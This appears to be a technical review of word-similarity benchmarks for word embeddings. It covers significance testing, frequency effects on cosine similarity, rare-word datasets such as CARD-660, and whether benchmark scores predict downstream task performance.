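The more alike the models are, the larger s is, and the smaller the gap needed for significance. The formula was derived for Pearson's r, so it is only approximate for Spearman's ρ.

Shalaby and Zadrozny (2015), in *Mined Semantic Analysis*, applied the test to their own method (MSA), which represents a word by related Wikipedia articles. MSA scored 0.73 on WordSim-353 and word2vec scored 0.71, and the two models correlated at 0.72. This gives s = 0.51 and Z = 0.78, for a p-value of about 0.22. Two equally good models would produce a lead of this size for MSA more than one time in five. (The paper's discussion gives the scores as 0.77 and 0.76, but only the figures in its results table reproduce the p-value.)

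The next table shows some of their other comparisons. ADW is an earlier method based on WordNet, and the MEN result uses a test portion of 1,000 pairs.

| Benchmark | Higher score | Lower score | Correlation between models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller–Charles | ADW, 0.90 | word2vec, 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.058 |
| RG-65 | ADW, 0.92 | word2vec, 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.003 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness subset | MSA, 0.71 | word2vec, 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.019 |
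| MEN | word2vec, 0.79 | MSA, 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.001 |

A gap of 0.08 is significant at the 5% level on RG-65 but not on the 30 Miller–Charles pairs, while a gap of 0.04 is significant on MEN. Of the 21 comparisons, 7 were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The p-values are one-sided, which is appropriate only if researchers decide beforehand which model they expect to score higher; otherwise they should be doubled.

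*Text Relatedness Based on a Word Thesaurus* (2014) and *Improving Correlation with Human Judgments by Integrating Semantic Similarity with Second--Order Vectors* (2016), among others, test differences with the Fisher transformation instead. The basic test is meant for correlations from two separate samples. When both embeddings are scored on the same word pairs, it tends to miss real differences unless it is adjusted for the overlap.

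A worse practice is to test each correlation separately for significance and compare the results, which *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* calls malpractice. This would rarely distinguish two embeddings, since nearly all embeddings correlate significantly with human ratings. The free software package *cocor* runs the paired tests using only the three correlations and the number of word pairs.

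### A minimum difference for each benchmark

Papers seldom publish the correlation between two models, so readers usually can't run Steiger's test. To get around this, Pushpendre Rastogi and colleagues assumed a value for that correlation in 2015 and calculated the minimum required difference for each benchmark. This table gives their results at the 5% level for a one-sided test.

| Benchmark | Models correlate at 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
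|---|---|---|---|
| Miller–Charles | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.138 |
| RG-65 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.092 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.087 | 0.067 | 0.039 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.052 | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| MEN | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.013 |

Rastogi's thesis, *Representation Learning for Words and Entities* (2019), explains that researchers were not reporting statistical significance even for very small datasets. It cites as an example the differences on WordSim-353 that Faruqui and others published in 2014.

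Hill and colleagues found that word2vec scored 0.655 on WordSim-353 and the 2012 embeddings scored 0.623. This gap of 0.032 is below all three WordSim-353 thresholds in the table. They also found that training word2vec on grammatical relations raised its SimLex-999 score from 0.414 to 0.446. This gap is also 0.032, but it exceeds the SimLex-999 threshold for models that correlate at 0.9. It is below the threshold for models that correlate at 0.7.

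A gap below the threshold can be significant even if the models correlate no more strongly than assumed, although Faruqui and colleagues say it cannot. Rastogi and colleagues looked for a gap that would be significant at every possible level of ρ, and the largest gap is needed when both models score near zero. At higher scores, a smaller gap is enough. If word2vec and the 2012 embeddings correlated at 0.9, Steiger's test would give a one-sided p-value of 0.04 for their gap on WordSim-353, although that gap is below the threshold of 0.039. At a correlation of 0.7, the p-value would be 0.14.

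The thresholds are therefore more reliable for showing that a gap is significant than for ruling it out. A gap above the threshold is significant if the models correlate at least as strongly as assumed, but a gap below it needs the full test.

The full test also supports part of Hill and colleagues' argument about grammatical relations. They expected grammatical contexts to help on strongly associated pairs. On the 333 most associated pairs, the gain from 0.260 to 0.347 would be significant even if the two versions of word2vec correlated at only 0.5. The gain over all of SimLex-999 is significant only if they correlate at about 0.8 or more.

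### Adding noise to the vectors

Batchkarov and colleagues also proposed a check on the benchmarks themselves. Random noise damages a model's vectors, so the model's score, ρ, should fall steadily as the noise increases. They added a random number between −n and n to every entry of every vector and raised n from 0 to 3.

As the noise increased, ρ fell towards zero on MEN with little variation. It fell similarly on WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 but varied more. On RG-65 and Miller–Charles, ρ sometimes rose, and Batchkarov and colleagues concluded that both datasets had failed.

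Le (2017), in *A Critique of a Critique of Word Similarity Datasets*, disputed this conclusion with an experiment that used artificial datasets of the same sizes as the real ones and added noise to artificial vectors. With five random samples of noise at each level, his graph closely resembled the original, including the occasional rises on the small lists. With 500 samples, the curves for the small lists were much smoother. The artificial Miller–Charles and RG-65 lists each sometimes passed the check. Since these lists contained no real words, their failures could not come from a poor choice of words, and Le concluded that the check reflects only the size of the dataset.

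The amount of noise in the original experiment supports Le. The word2vec vectors had an average length of 2.4. If they had 100 entries each, noise with n = 1 would have a typical length of about 5.8, more than twice that of the vectors. Over most of the range, the vectors would be largely noise and ρ would be small, so chance could easily raise it from one step to the next on a list of 30 or 65 pairs. The check adds little to the standard deviations from the bootstrap. It also could not detect a long list whose ratings measure the wrong thing, because noise would lower the scores on that list too.

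### Tuning on the test pairs

Sampling error makes it riskier to choose a model's settings using the same word pairs used to test it. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings, and the resulting models all score around 0.7 and correlate with each other at 0.9. Steiger's formula implies that, through luck alone, the best of the 20 will beat the typical score by an average of about 0.02 on WordSim-353 and 0.05 on RG-65.

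Chiu and colleagues trained word2vec with nine window sizes, and their scores show the effect of list size. The window is the number of neighbouring words on each side that the model learns from. On MEN, a much longer list than Miller–Charles, ρ rose smoothly and levelled off at 0.724 to 0.725 for the three largest windows. On the 30 Miller–Charles pairs, the scores for windows of 4, 5, 8, 16, 20 and 25 words were 0.790, 0.763, 0.789, 0.811, 0.832 and 0.800. A researcher tuning on Miller–Charles would choose a window of 20, although that window does not stand out on MEN.

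Splitting each list into a part for tuning and a part for testing would prevent this, and some researchers have done so. But Faruqui and colleagues point out that the lists are already short, with 781 pairs on average, and that results aren't comparable when researchers split the lists differently. Testing on half of WordSim-353 would widen the interval around a score of 0.64 from 0.57–0.70 to 0.54–0.72. Other researchers choose the settings with the best average over many tests, or those that beat a standard set of vectors on most of them. This reduces the influence of a lucky score on one short list.

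Tuning on one list and testing on another is a fair test only if the lists don't overlap. Shalaby and Zadrozny tuned MSA on WordSim-353, then tested it on that list's similarity and relatedness subsets and on Miller–Charles and RG-65, which also share pairs with it. MEN was the only word-pair list in their study with a separate origin, and word2vec did significantly better than MSA on it. MSA's win on the relatedness subset is therefore weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.019 would normally be.

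### Unequal coverage and repeated training

Steiger's test also requires both models to score the same pairs, and models with different vocabularies may not. *Sparse PPMI Graph Averaging for Random Indexing Embeddings* (Loganathan, Anand and colleagues, 2026) trained vectors on a collection of fairy tales. The vocabulary covered 889 of the 999 pairs in SimLex-999 but only 225 of the 353 in WordSim-353. A score on those 225 pairs is less precise than one on the full list.

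Some recent papers compare models only on shared pairs. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) examines the vectors that language models store for their vocabulary entries, and leaves out a pair if either word has no entry. Its comparison with GloVe uses the 983 SimLex-999 pairs that both vocabularies cover.

*The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) gives each word a separate vector for each grammatical role, such as the object of a verb. It tests four ways to build these vectors on the two WordSim-353 subsets. The share of pairs covered ranged from 53% to 87% depending on the role, but for any one role all four methods were tested on the same pairs. Coverage therefore cannot explain differences between the methods, though it could explain some of the differences between roles.

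Training also adds randomness to the score. Word2vec starts from random numbers and learns from randomly drawn words, so two runs on the same text produce different vectors, especially for rare words. Averaging the scores of several runs reduces this variation, but not the error from the choice of word pairs, because every run is tested on the same pairs.

A published margin of error may cover only one source of error. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports a ρ of 0.705 ± 0.013 on SimLex-999 and 0.668 ± 0.008 on MTurk-771, a list of 771 pairs rated for relatedness. The vectors came from a language model with 48 worked examples in its prompt. On MTurk-771, sampling error from the choice of pairs should alone give a standard error of about 0.02, more than twice the published margin. That margin therefore probably reflects variation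 between repetitions, for example with different worked examples, and not the choice of pairs.

### Do recent papers report the uncertainty?

Papers from late 2025 and 2026 still compare models on word-similarity lists without confidence intervals for ρ. This omission matters more when the scores are close. *One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) reports that a commercial embedding model scored 0.692 on SimLex-999, compared with 0.48 for the best earlier static embedding. Sampling error cannot explain a gap of 0.21, and choosing the best of eight prompts on the test pairs is unlikely to account for much of it. But the paper's two best models on WordSim-353 scored 0.811 and 0.805, which is effectively a tie.

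Phan-Tat and colleagues print the best method for each grammatical role in bold. One winner leads by only 0.485 to 0.481 on 120 pairs, but even two models that correlate with each other at 0.9 would need a gap of about 0.06 for the difference to count. They also highlight a comparison between two ways of training word2vec. Vectors that researchers usually discard as a by-product beat directly trained ones for 9 of 14 roles on the similarity subset, but 14 coin tosses produce at least nine heads 21% of the time. The roles are also not independent trials, because they share many word pairs.

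*What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* (Xue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives words separate vectors for their uses as nouns, verbs and adjectives. It reports averages over three training runs and states that no significance test was done. On SimVerb-3500, a list of 3,500 verb pairs, the separate vectors raised ρ by 0.016 to 0.033 in all eight combinations of vector length and window size. Gains of that size on such a long list are probably real, at least if the models correlate strongly. The same change raised scores by up to 0.122 on the Miller–Charles pairs and by up to 0.057 on RG-65. Both gains are below the minimum differences for models that correlate at 0.9, so relying on them would require a paired test.

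Loganathan and colleagues give 95% intervals for their analogy test but not for their word-similarity scores. On analogies, their method raises accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, with an interval of 6.9 to 15.9, which they calculate by resampling both the five training runs and the questions. The same procedure would work for word similarity, with word pairs in place of questions.

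## How does word frequency distort the scores?

The classic lists consist mostly of common words, so a score on them is little evidence of how well a model represents the rare words that make up most of its vocabulary. Resampling a benchmark's word pairs doesn't solve this problem, because it only shows how much the score would vary on other pairs of the same kind.

Frequency can also distort the scores for common words. Cosine similarity removes the effect of vector length, but a vector's direction can still depend on how often the word appeared in the training text, so the cosine can partly reflect how common the words are.

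### How much vectors reveal about frequency

In *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015) tested whether a simple classifier could tell frequent words from rare ones using only their vectors. They compared six sets of embeddings, all trained on Wikipedia text from about the same date, and scaled every vector to the same length. They varied the cutoff between "rare" and "frequent" from 100 to 50,000 occurrences.

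The classifier beat chance on all six sets. With the boundary at 1,000 occurrences or fewer, it was almost always right on GloVe and on TSCCA, a method that compresses a table of co-occurrence counts. GloVe and CBOW, a version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours, had the best results on the similarity lists and related tests, but they encoded very different amounts of frequency information. Schnabel and colleagues conclude that most of the difference comes from the training methods rather than the language itself.

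To see whether frequency affects cosine, they took the embeddings that Collobert and Weston had published and found the 1,000 nearest neighbours of every word in WordSim-353. The closest neighbours tended to be more common words than the distant ones. Schnabel and colleagues summarise the trend as a power law, in which a frequency rank of 1 means the most common word:

nn-rank ≈ 1000 × corpus-rank^0.17

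Faruqui and colleagues read this formula as converting a word's frequency rank into the average rank of its 1,000 nearest neighbours. On that reading, the neighbours of the 100th most common word have an average rank of about 2,200, and those of the 10,000th most common word about 4,800. Faruqui and colleagues conclude that words of similar frequency end up closer together than their meanings justify.

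Judging by those numbers, common words would be close to rare and common words alike, not just to each other. The vocabulary had 103,647 words, so words picked at random would have an average rank of about 52,000. By the formula, both words have neighbours far more common than that, and a hundredfold difference in the words' own ranks only about doubles the average rank of their neighbours.

The experiment doesn't establish this either, because it averaged over all the WordSim-353 words instead of comparing common ones with rare ones. The formula also doesn't fit the published graph, whose frequency axis runs from about 10,000 to 100,000. That leaves only the general trend in one set of vectors, and meaning could explain part of it, since common words may well have common near-synonyms.

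### Hubs and shared directions

Researchers call a vector a hub if it is close to a large number of other vectors. Hubs can arise when all the vectors in a model share a common part. Suppose the vectors of unrelated words each have the same shared part, of length 1, plus a part of their own at right angles to the shared part and to every other word's own part. If the words' own parts have length 2, any two of the words have a cosine of 0.2. But a word whose own part has length 0.5 has a cosine of 0.4 with each of them, even though it is no closer to them in meaning.

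Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that the vectors in every set of embeddings they tested share a common component. The average vector would be close to zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, but in five English sets it was 25% to 54% as long as a typical vector. Even after they subtracted this average, a handful of directions out of 300 accounted for much of the remaining variation. A graph of the two strongest directions visibly separated common words from rare ones, though they don't report a figure for how closely these directions track frequency.

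The average dot product of two randomly chosen vectors equals the squared length of the average vector. Based on the published lengths of these average vectors, two random words should have a cosine of roughly 0.11 in the word2vec vectors trained on Google News, 0.14 in GloVe and 0.29 in a skip-gram model trained on Wikipedia. This baseline similarity distorts the ranking of pairs, and therefore ρ, because it varies between words, partly with their frequency. If it were the same for every pair, the ranking and ρ would not change.

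Mu and Viswanath's remedy is to subtract the average vector μ, find the directions u₁, u₂, … along which the vectors vary most, and remove the strongest D of them:

v′ = v − μ − Σ (uᵢ · v) uᵢ

This is the reverse of the usual way to simplify data, which keeps the strongest directions and discards the weakest. Their rule of thumb is to remove one direction for every 100 numbers in a vector. For vectors of 300 numbers, they removed three directions from word2vec and two from GloVe. The table shows Spearman's ρ before and after for five of their seven lists.

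| Benchmark | word2vec before | word2vec after | GloVe before | GloVe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG-65 | 0.761 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.744 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.683 | 0.691 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.442 | 0.451 | 0.408 | 0.450 |
| MEN | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.805 | 0.818 |
| Rare Words | 0.537 | 0.543 | 0.464 | 0.520 |

GloVe's score on RG-65 fell by 0.026, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. That drop is well within the sampling error for 65 pairs, and so are most of word2vec's gains. GloVe's gain of 0.041 on SimLex-999 is large enough to be meaningful.

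The gains fit the idea that frequency is part of the problem. GloVe gained an average of 0.024 over all seven lists and word2vec about 0.010, and in Schnabel and colleagues' test, GloVe was one of the two sets of embeddings that encoded frequency most clearly. GloVe's largest gain was on Rare Words, which often pairs a common word with an uncommon one. But the removed directions may carry other information too, so the gains don't isolate the effect of frequency.

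### Frequent words in BERT

In a contextual model, a word's frequency affects how far apart its vectors are in different sentences. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) studies this in BERT, using pairs of sentences that contain the same word. The word has the same meaning in some pairs, such as "avoid the company of gamblers" and "avoided the ball", and different meanings in others, such as "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water".

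Zhou and colleagues found that the more often a word occurred in BERT's training text, the lower the cosine between its vectors from two sentences. Frequency alone explained 13% of the variation in cosine when the word had the same meaning in both sentences and 14% when the meanings differed. The effect remained after they controlled for the word's number of senses, its part of speech and whether it had the same form in both sentences.

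They then treated a cosine above 0.8 as a prediction that the meaning was the same, and divided the pairs into ten groups by word frequency. In the group with the most frequent words, people had labeled 54% of the pairs as having the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above 0.8.

A second dataset has human similarity ratings for pairs of words in sentences, including pairs of different words. In this dataset, frequency explained 12% of the variation in cosine similarity for pairs of the same word and 6% for pairs of different words. Frequent words still had lower cosines than rare words that people had rated equally similar.

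Zhou and colleagues suggest a geometric reason. A frequent word appears in more varied contexts during training, and BERT spreads its vectors over a larger region, so any two of the word's vectors are likely to be further apart. For each of 39,621 words, they collected ten vectors from Wikipedia sentences and measured the radius of the smallest sphere containing all ten. The radius correlated with log frequency at 0.62. Common words also tend to have more senses, but frequency helped to predict the radius even after they controlled for the number of senses.

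*Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) found the same tendency with another version of BERT and proposed a correction based on vector length. For pairs with different meanings, the correlation between cosine and log frequency was −0.21, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation instead of 14%. The paper used only BERT's last layer, whereas Zhou and colleagues averaged four, and it counted words only in a collection of books. The size of the effect evidently depends on such choices.

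These experiments compare words in single sentences. For a list such as SimLex-999, researchers often average each word's vectors over many sentences before comparing words. Averaging should cancel much of the variation among a word's vectors, so the effect on a benchmark score could well be smaller.

*Rethinking Word Similarity* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) replaces cosine with a classifier trained to recognise which word a BERT vector belongs to. It measures the similarity of two words as the probability that the classifier mistakes one for the other. This raised ρ from 0.59 to 0.66 on MEN, from 0.54 to 0.67 on WordSim-353 and from 0.39 to 0.44 on SimLex-999. One reason for trying it was that cosine underestimates the similarity of frequent words, but the paper doesn't report scores separately for common and rare words. The classifier also learns how much weight to give each part of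 the vector, and that alone could explain the gains.

### What the classic lists leave out

An experiment by Xue and colleagues shows how little the usual benchmarks depend on rare words. They had trained 2.06 million vectors on Wikipedia, one for each word in each part of speech, and compressed them by keeping more dimensions for frequent words than for rare ones. In one version, the vectors kept an average of 25 of their 300 dimensions. Words seen at least 1,000 times, about 3% of the total, kept their vectors almost intact. Words seen fewer than 100 times made up 86% of the total. Each of these got the average vector for rare words of its part of speech, scaled to its original vector's length, so any two rare verbs had a cosine of 1.

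This hardly changed most of the scores. With a window of one word on each side, ρ went from 0.469 to 0.472 on the nouns in SimLex-999, from 0.733 to 0.731 on MEN, and from 0.371 to 0.367 on SimVerb-3500. It fell clearly only on the nouns in Rare Words, from 0.373 to 0.289. A model can therefore lose the meanings of most words in its vocabulary and still score about the same on the other three lists.

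How much this matters depends on the application. The words seen fewer than 100 times make up 86% of the vocabulary but at most about 7% of the running text. A program that sorts news stories by topic may not need them, but one that searches medical records may depend on them.

### The Rare Word set

Thang Luong, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning created the Rare Word set in 2013 to test uncommon words. Each of its 2,034 pairs starts with a word drawn at random from Wikipedia, where it occurs between 5 and 10,000 times. The word also had to appear in WordNet, to exclude misspellings and other junk. The second word comes from a WordNet entry directly linked to the first, for example as a broader category. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk stated whether they knew the word, then rated the pair from 0 to 10. Each pair received up to ten ratings.

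*Card-660* argues that many of these raters did not know the words well enough. A bluejacket is a navy sailor and a submariner is one kind of sailor, but *bluejacket–submariner* scores only 0.43, while a category and its direct member average 6.62 in SimLex-999. *Tricolour–flag* scores 5.80, but *tricolor–flag*, with the American spelling, scores 0.71. A rater can also know one meaning of a word and miss another, which would explain why *decomposition–algebra* scores 0.75.

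A further problem is that every pair was chosen from words that WordNet links, so the list has few unrelated pairs, and about 72% of the scores are in the upper half of the scale. By the paper's estimate, 78% of the pairs consist of a category and one of its members or of words that WordNet marks as similar. These pairs make up 66% of even the lowest-scoring quarter, although one would expect them to have the highest scores.

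A rough calculation in *Card-660* gives an average correlation of 0.40 between two raters, compared with 0.67 for SimLex-999. As with WordSim-353, the ceiling on a model's score is much higher than this. For ten raters at that correlation, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.87, which puts the ceiling at about 0.93. One rater's scores should correlate with the group average at about 0.59, and the mean of two raters' scores at about 0.70. The best model in the paper scored 0.617, about as well as one person.

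The examples are more damaging than the agreement figure, because raters can agree closely even when most of them don't know a word. A model that has learned the naval sense of *bluejacket* loses points because its score differs from theirs.

### What CARD-660 changed

CARD-660 took 660 hand-picked rare words from sources such as news, film reviews, Twitter and biomedical texts. The words include *skyglow*, *erythroleukemia* and *2mrw* ("tomorrow"), as well as names such as Stephen Hawking. It gave each word a random target score and then matched it with a partner chosen to fit that score, which spread the pairs evenly over the scale. Some pairs, such as *infection–inflection*, look alike but have unrelated meanings, to catch models that rely on spelling.

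Eight researchers and graduate students in computational linguistics and related fields rated every pair. They had dictionary definitions for some words and instructions to look up the others. The scale runs from 0 to 4, with an example for each point:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Synonyms | car – automobile |
| 3 | Similar, different in details | car – truck |
| 2 | Closely related but not similar | car – driver |
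| 1 | Same domain or a slight relation | car – tarmac |
| 0 | Unrelated | car – sky |

This places related pairs in the middle of the scale, below any similar pair, whereas raters for WordSim-353 had to decide the order for themselves.

After the first round, each rater looked again at any pair where their score was at least one point away from the average of the other seven. They could keep their original score. On average, raters changed or reconsidered about 14% of the pairs, which raised the correlation between two raters from 0.81 to 0.89. The 0.89 is hard to compare with other datasets, because raters who had to reconsider a score knew that the others disagreed. The 0.81 is twice the estimate for the Rare Word set, but it is partly due to the even spread of pairs, and looking up unfamiliar words must have helped too.

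Models do far worse on CARD-660 than on the Rare Word set, partly because of gaps in their vocabularies. The word2vec vectors trained on Google News have three million entries but lack at least one word in 75% of the CARD-660 pairs, and they score 0.074. fastText uses spelling, so it lacks a word in only 5% of the pairs, but it still scores just 0.204, compared with 0.482 on the Rare Word set. Its main problem is therefore the vectors themselves. Spelling is a poor guide to the meaning of words like *honeymoon*, which has little to do with honey or the moon.

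Missing words also complicate comparisons on the Rare Word set. The same Google News vectors score 0.537 in Mu and Viswanath's paper and 0.453 in *Card-660*. About 10% of the pairs contain a word that these vectors lack, and the two papers probably treated those pairs differently.

### Rare words from one training run to the next

Training text contains fewer examples of a rare word, so chance has more influence on its vector. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec ten times on the same newspaper text with different random starting points. They measured the share of each word's ten nearest neighbours that stayed the same from one run to another.

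Rarer words generally had less stable neighbours, but stability varied widely among words of medium frequency. Words that occurred 100 to 200 times were often unstable too. In three models trained on arts coverage from the *New York Times*, any two models shared on average only four of the ten nearest neighbours of *international*. Its closest neighbour was *ballet* in one model, *metropolitan* in another and *national* in the third.

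Wendlandt and colleagues also tried to predict stability from many factors, such as a word's part of speech, the training text and the embedding method. Together the factors explained 30% of the variation. Frequency alone explained less than 1%, and leaving it out did not change the total. However, the analysis covers only the 2,521 words that appeared in all seven of their text collections, which excludes most rare words. It also compares models trained on different texts and with different methods, so a word's neighbours may change for many reasons other than frequency. The result does not contradict the trend across repeated runs of word2vec on one text.

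The problem is also worse for some methods than others. GloVe's neighbours were about equally stable at all frequencies. Wendlandt and colleagues averaged word2vec cosines over ten runs and compared them with human scores on WordSim-353 and two other lists. Pairs with more stable words had slightly smaller errors.

Newer models show a similar pattern when researchers compare different models instead of repeated runs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compared pairs of language models and pairs of text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into vectors. The more frequent a word was, the more the two models tended to agree about its nearest neighbours. Within a family of models, this link with frequency was typically stronger for the larger ones. This suggests that models represent common words more consistently, but it doesn't show whether their cosines for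 those words are too high or too low.

### How to test for the effect of frequency

The simplest test for a frequency effect is to sort a benchmark's pairs by the frequency of the rarer word, divide them into bands and calculate ρ for each. Each band has fewer pairs than the full benchmark, so its ρ is less precise. A third of SimLex-999 is 333 pairs, for which a ρ of 0.40 has a 95% interval of about 0.30 to 0.49, so only large differences between bands would be detectable.

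Schnabel and colleagues used frequency bands in a test where people saw four words, three of them close together in an embedding, and had to pick the one that didn't belong. They chose an odd word about as frequent as the other three so that rarity would not give the answer away. CBOW and the Collobert–Weston embeddings did about equally well on rare and frequent words, while the other four embeddings did worse on rare ones.

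Another test keeps all the pairs together and removes the influence of frequency by calculation. This is a partial correlation:

ρ(m,h | f) = [ρ(m,h) − ρ(m,f) ρ(h,f)] / √[(1 − ρ(m,f)²)(1 − ρ(h,f)²)]

Suppose a model's cosines correlate with human scores at 0.40 and with word frequency at 0.35. If the human scores also correlate with frequency, at 0.40, the partial correlation between cosines and human scores, controlling for frequency, is 0.30, so frequency has raised the model's score. If the human scores are uncorrelated with frequency, the partial correlation is 0.43, because frequency adds noise to the cosines and lowers the score. The direction of the effect can therefore depend on which word pairs are in the benchmark. GloVe's higher scores after Mu and Viswanath removed the dominant directions from its vectors would fit the second case.

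Zhou and colleagues used the average log frequency of the two words, which shows whether a pair is common or rare. Testing whether cosine is higher when two words are equally common requires the difference between their log frequencies. For example, a pair whose words each occur 10,000 times has the same average log frequency as a pair whose words occur 1,000 and 100,000 times, but the words in the second pair differ in frequency by a factor of 100.

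A frequency-only baseline is even easier to compute. It ranks the pairs by how close their two words are in frequency and correlates that ranking with the human scores. If the baseline scores 0.05 on a list where a model scores 0.65, similar frequency can hardly explain the model's success. A baseline of 0.30 would justify calculating the partial correlation as well.

The most direct measurement so far comes from Zhou and colleagues, who predicted human ratings of words in sentences. Their predictions explained 44.3% of the variation in the ratings without word frequency and 44.6% with it, equivalent to raising a correlation from 0.666 to 0.668. Frequency clearly affects BERT's cosines, but a simple correction for it barely improves the match with human ratings. They conclude that a linear adjustment will not solve the problem, which leaves open whether a more complicated one would.

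The nearest equivalent for static embeddings is the change after removing dominant directions, which ranges from a loss of 0.026 to a gain of 0.056. None of these studies reports a frequency-only baseline or a partial correlation for RG-65, WordSim-353 or SimLex-999, so we can't tell from them how much of a score on those lists comes from frequency. Both calculations need only the published ratings, the model's cosines and a table of word counts.

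## Does a high score predict performance on other tasks?

A distorted score could still be useful if the embeddings that score highest also work best in applications. Researchers test this by scoring a set of embeddings on word-similarity lists and on other tasks, then correlating the results. The correlations range from nearly −1 to 1, depending on how the embeddings differ and what the other task requires.

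### Window size and three tagging tasks

The best-known evidence against using word-similarity scores to predict performance on other tasks comes from Chiu and colleagues. They trained word2vec's skip-gram model nine times on the same 3.8 billion words, mostly from Wikipedia and news, and varied only the context window, from 1 to 30 words on each side.

They then gave each set of vectors to a small neural network that labels words in text, reading five words at a time. It had to label parts of speech, divide sentences into phrases (chunking), and find the names of people, places and organisations (named-entity recognition). They kept the vectors fixed during training because adjusting them would have blurred the differences between the sets.

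The table shows five of the nine windows. The F-score combines the share of the network's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it finds, and has a maximum of 100.

| Window | WordSim-353 (ρ) | SimLex-999 (ρ) | Parts of speech (% correct) | Chunking (F-score) | Names (F-score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.621 | 0.344 | 96.9 | 91.4 | 85.2 |
| 5 | 0.673 | 0.314 | 96.7 | 90.5 | 84.8 |
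| 16 | 0.699 | 0.291 | 96.1 | 88.2 | 84.1 |
| 25 | 0.700 | 0.281 | 95.6 | 86.9 | 84.0 |
| 30 | 0.698 | 0.271 | 95.3 | 86.0 | 83.7 |

A researcher who chose the window size by WordSim-353 score would pick 25. Compared with a window of 1, a window of 25 raises the share of words given the wrong part of speech from 3.1% to 4.4% and lowers the chunking score by 4.5 points.

Chiu and colleagues ranked the nine embeddings on each benchmark and each task, and correlated the rankings.

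| Benchmark | Parts of speech (ρ) | Chunking | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.83 |
| WordSim-353 | −0.88 | −0.90 | −0.75 |
| Miller–Charles | −0.90 | −0.87 | −0.77 |
| MTurk-287 | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.29 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Six of the eight benchmarks had negative correlations with all three tasks, and Chiu and colleagues conclude that choosing at random would be better than relying on any of the six. (Their discussion names MTurk-287 as the second positive case, but the figures it quotes belong to MTurk-771. The published row for Rare Words also repeats the one for MTurk-287. Recalculated from the scores, its correlations are −0.40, −0.42 and −0.19.)

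#### Why the window matters

In the sentence "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a window of one word around *discovers* contains only *scientist* and *star*. Words that regularly appear between two such nouns are likely to be verbs, so narrow windows give similar vectors to words with the same grammatical function. A wider window adds *telescope*, which is a weak clue to the grammar of *discovers* but a strong clue to the topic. Wide windows therefore give similar vectors to words from the same subject area, even if their grammatical functions differ.

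Wide context windows help on WordSim-353 and MEN because these benchmarks give high scores to related words, but they hurt on SimLex-999 because it gives low scores to words that are related but dissimilar. The two subsets of WordSim-353 partly support this explanation. As the window grew from 1 to 30, ρ rose from 0.54 to 0.65 on the relatedness subset but only from 0.75 to 0.78 on the similarity subset.

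#### What the experiment leaves open

Nine embeddings that differ in one setting provide much less evidence than nine unrelated ones. If two scores both fall steadily as the window grows, their rankings correlate at 1, whatever the reason for either fall. SimLex-999 and chunking both fell at every step, so their correlation of 1.00 shows only that they fell together. The less regular results can change greatly when one embedding is removed. MTurk-771 peaks at a window of 4, and leaving out the embedding with a window of 1 raises its correlation with chunking from 0.28 to 0.83.

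Knowledge of a word's function also helps with all three tasks. The experiment shows that narrow windows are good for both SimLex-999 and tagging. Wide windows could well be an advantage for sorting documents by topic, so the embedding with the highest SimLex-999 score may not be the best one for that task.

Chiu and colleagues found strong correlations between intrinsic test scores and downstream performance, most of them negative. Some later descriptions misstate this result. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019), for example, cites their experiment for the claim that intrinsic tests have no correlation with downstream performance.

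### The same tagger with different embeddings

Wang and colleagues objected in 2019 that people rarely choose between embeddings that differ only in window size. They used the same tagging network and the same three tagging datasets, but compared embeddings trained on one Wikipedia text by six methods. These were skip-gram, CBOW, GloVe, fastText, ngram2vec (which also learns from short phrases) and Dict2vec (which also learns from dictionary definitions). They also tested the embeddings on sentiment analysis (deciding whether a film review is favourable) and English-to-French translation.

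Their published scores for the six embeddings give these rank correlations:

| Task | WordSim-353 (ρ) | SimLex-999 (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Chunking | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Names | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Film reviews, convolutional network | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.83 |

In this experiment, WordSim-353 correlates positively with performance on the tagging tasks, and more strongly than SimLex-999 does. With only six embeddings, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the difference between the two benchmarks may be due to chance. But the negative correlations in the earlier experiment evidently came from varying the window, and don't apply to every choice between embeddings.

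Wang and colleagues based their own conclusions on 16 embeddings. They added ready-made GloVe and fastText vectors to the six, then a post-processed version of each of the eight. Using Pearson's r, they found that no intrinsic test correlated highly with the tagging tasks. Word similarity correlated more closely with translation, and analogy questions (*Paris* is to *France* as *Tokyo* is to what?) with sentiment. Their explanation is that translation depends on matching individual words, while tagging depends more on word order. The tagging result is less favourable than the one for the six embeddings alone, so the answer depends heavily on which embeddings are compared.

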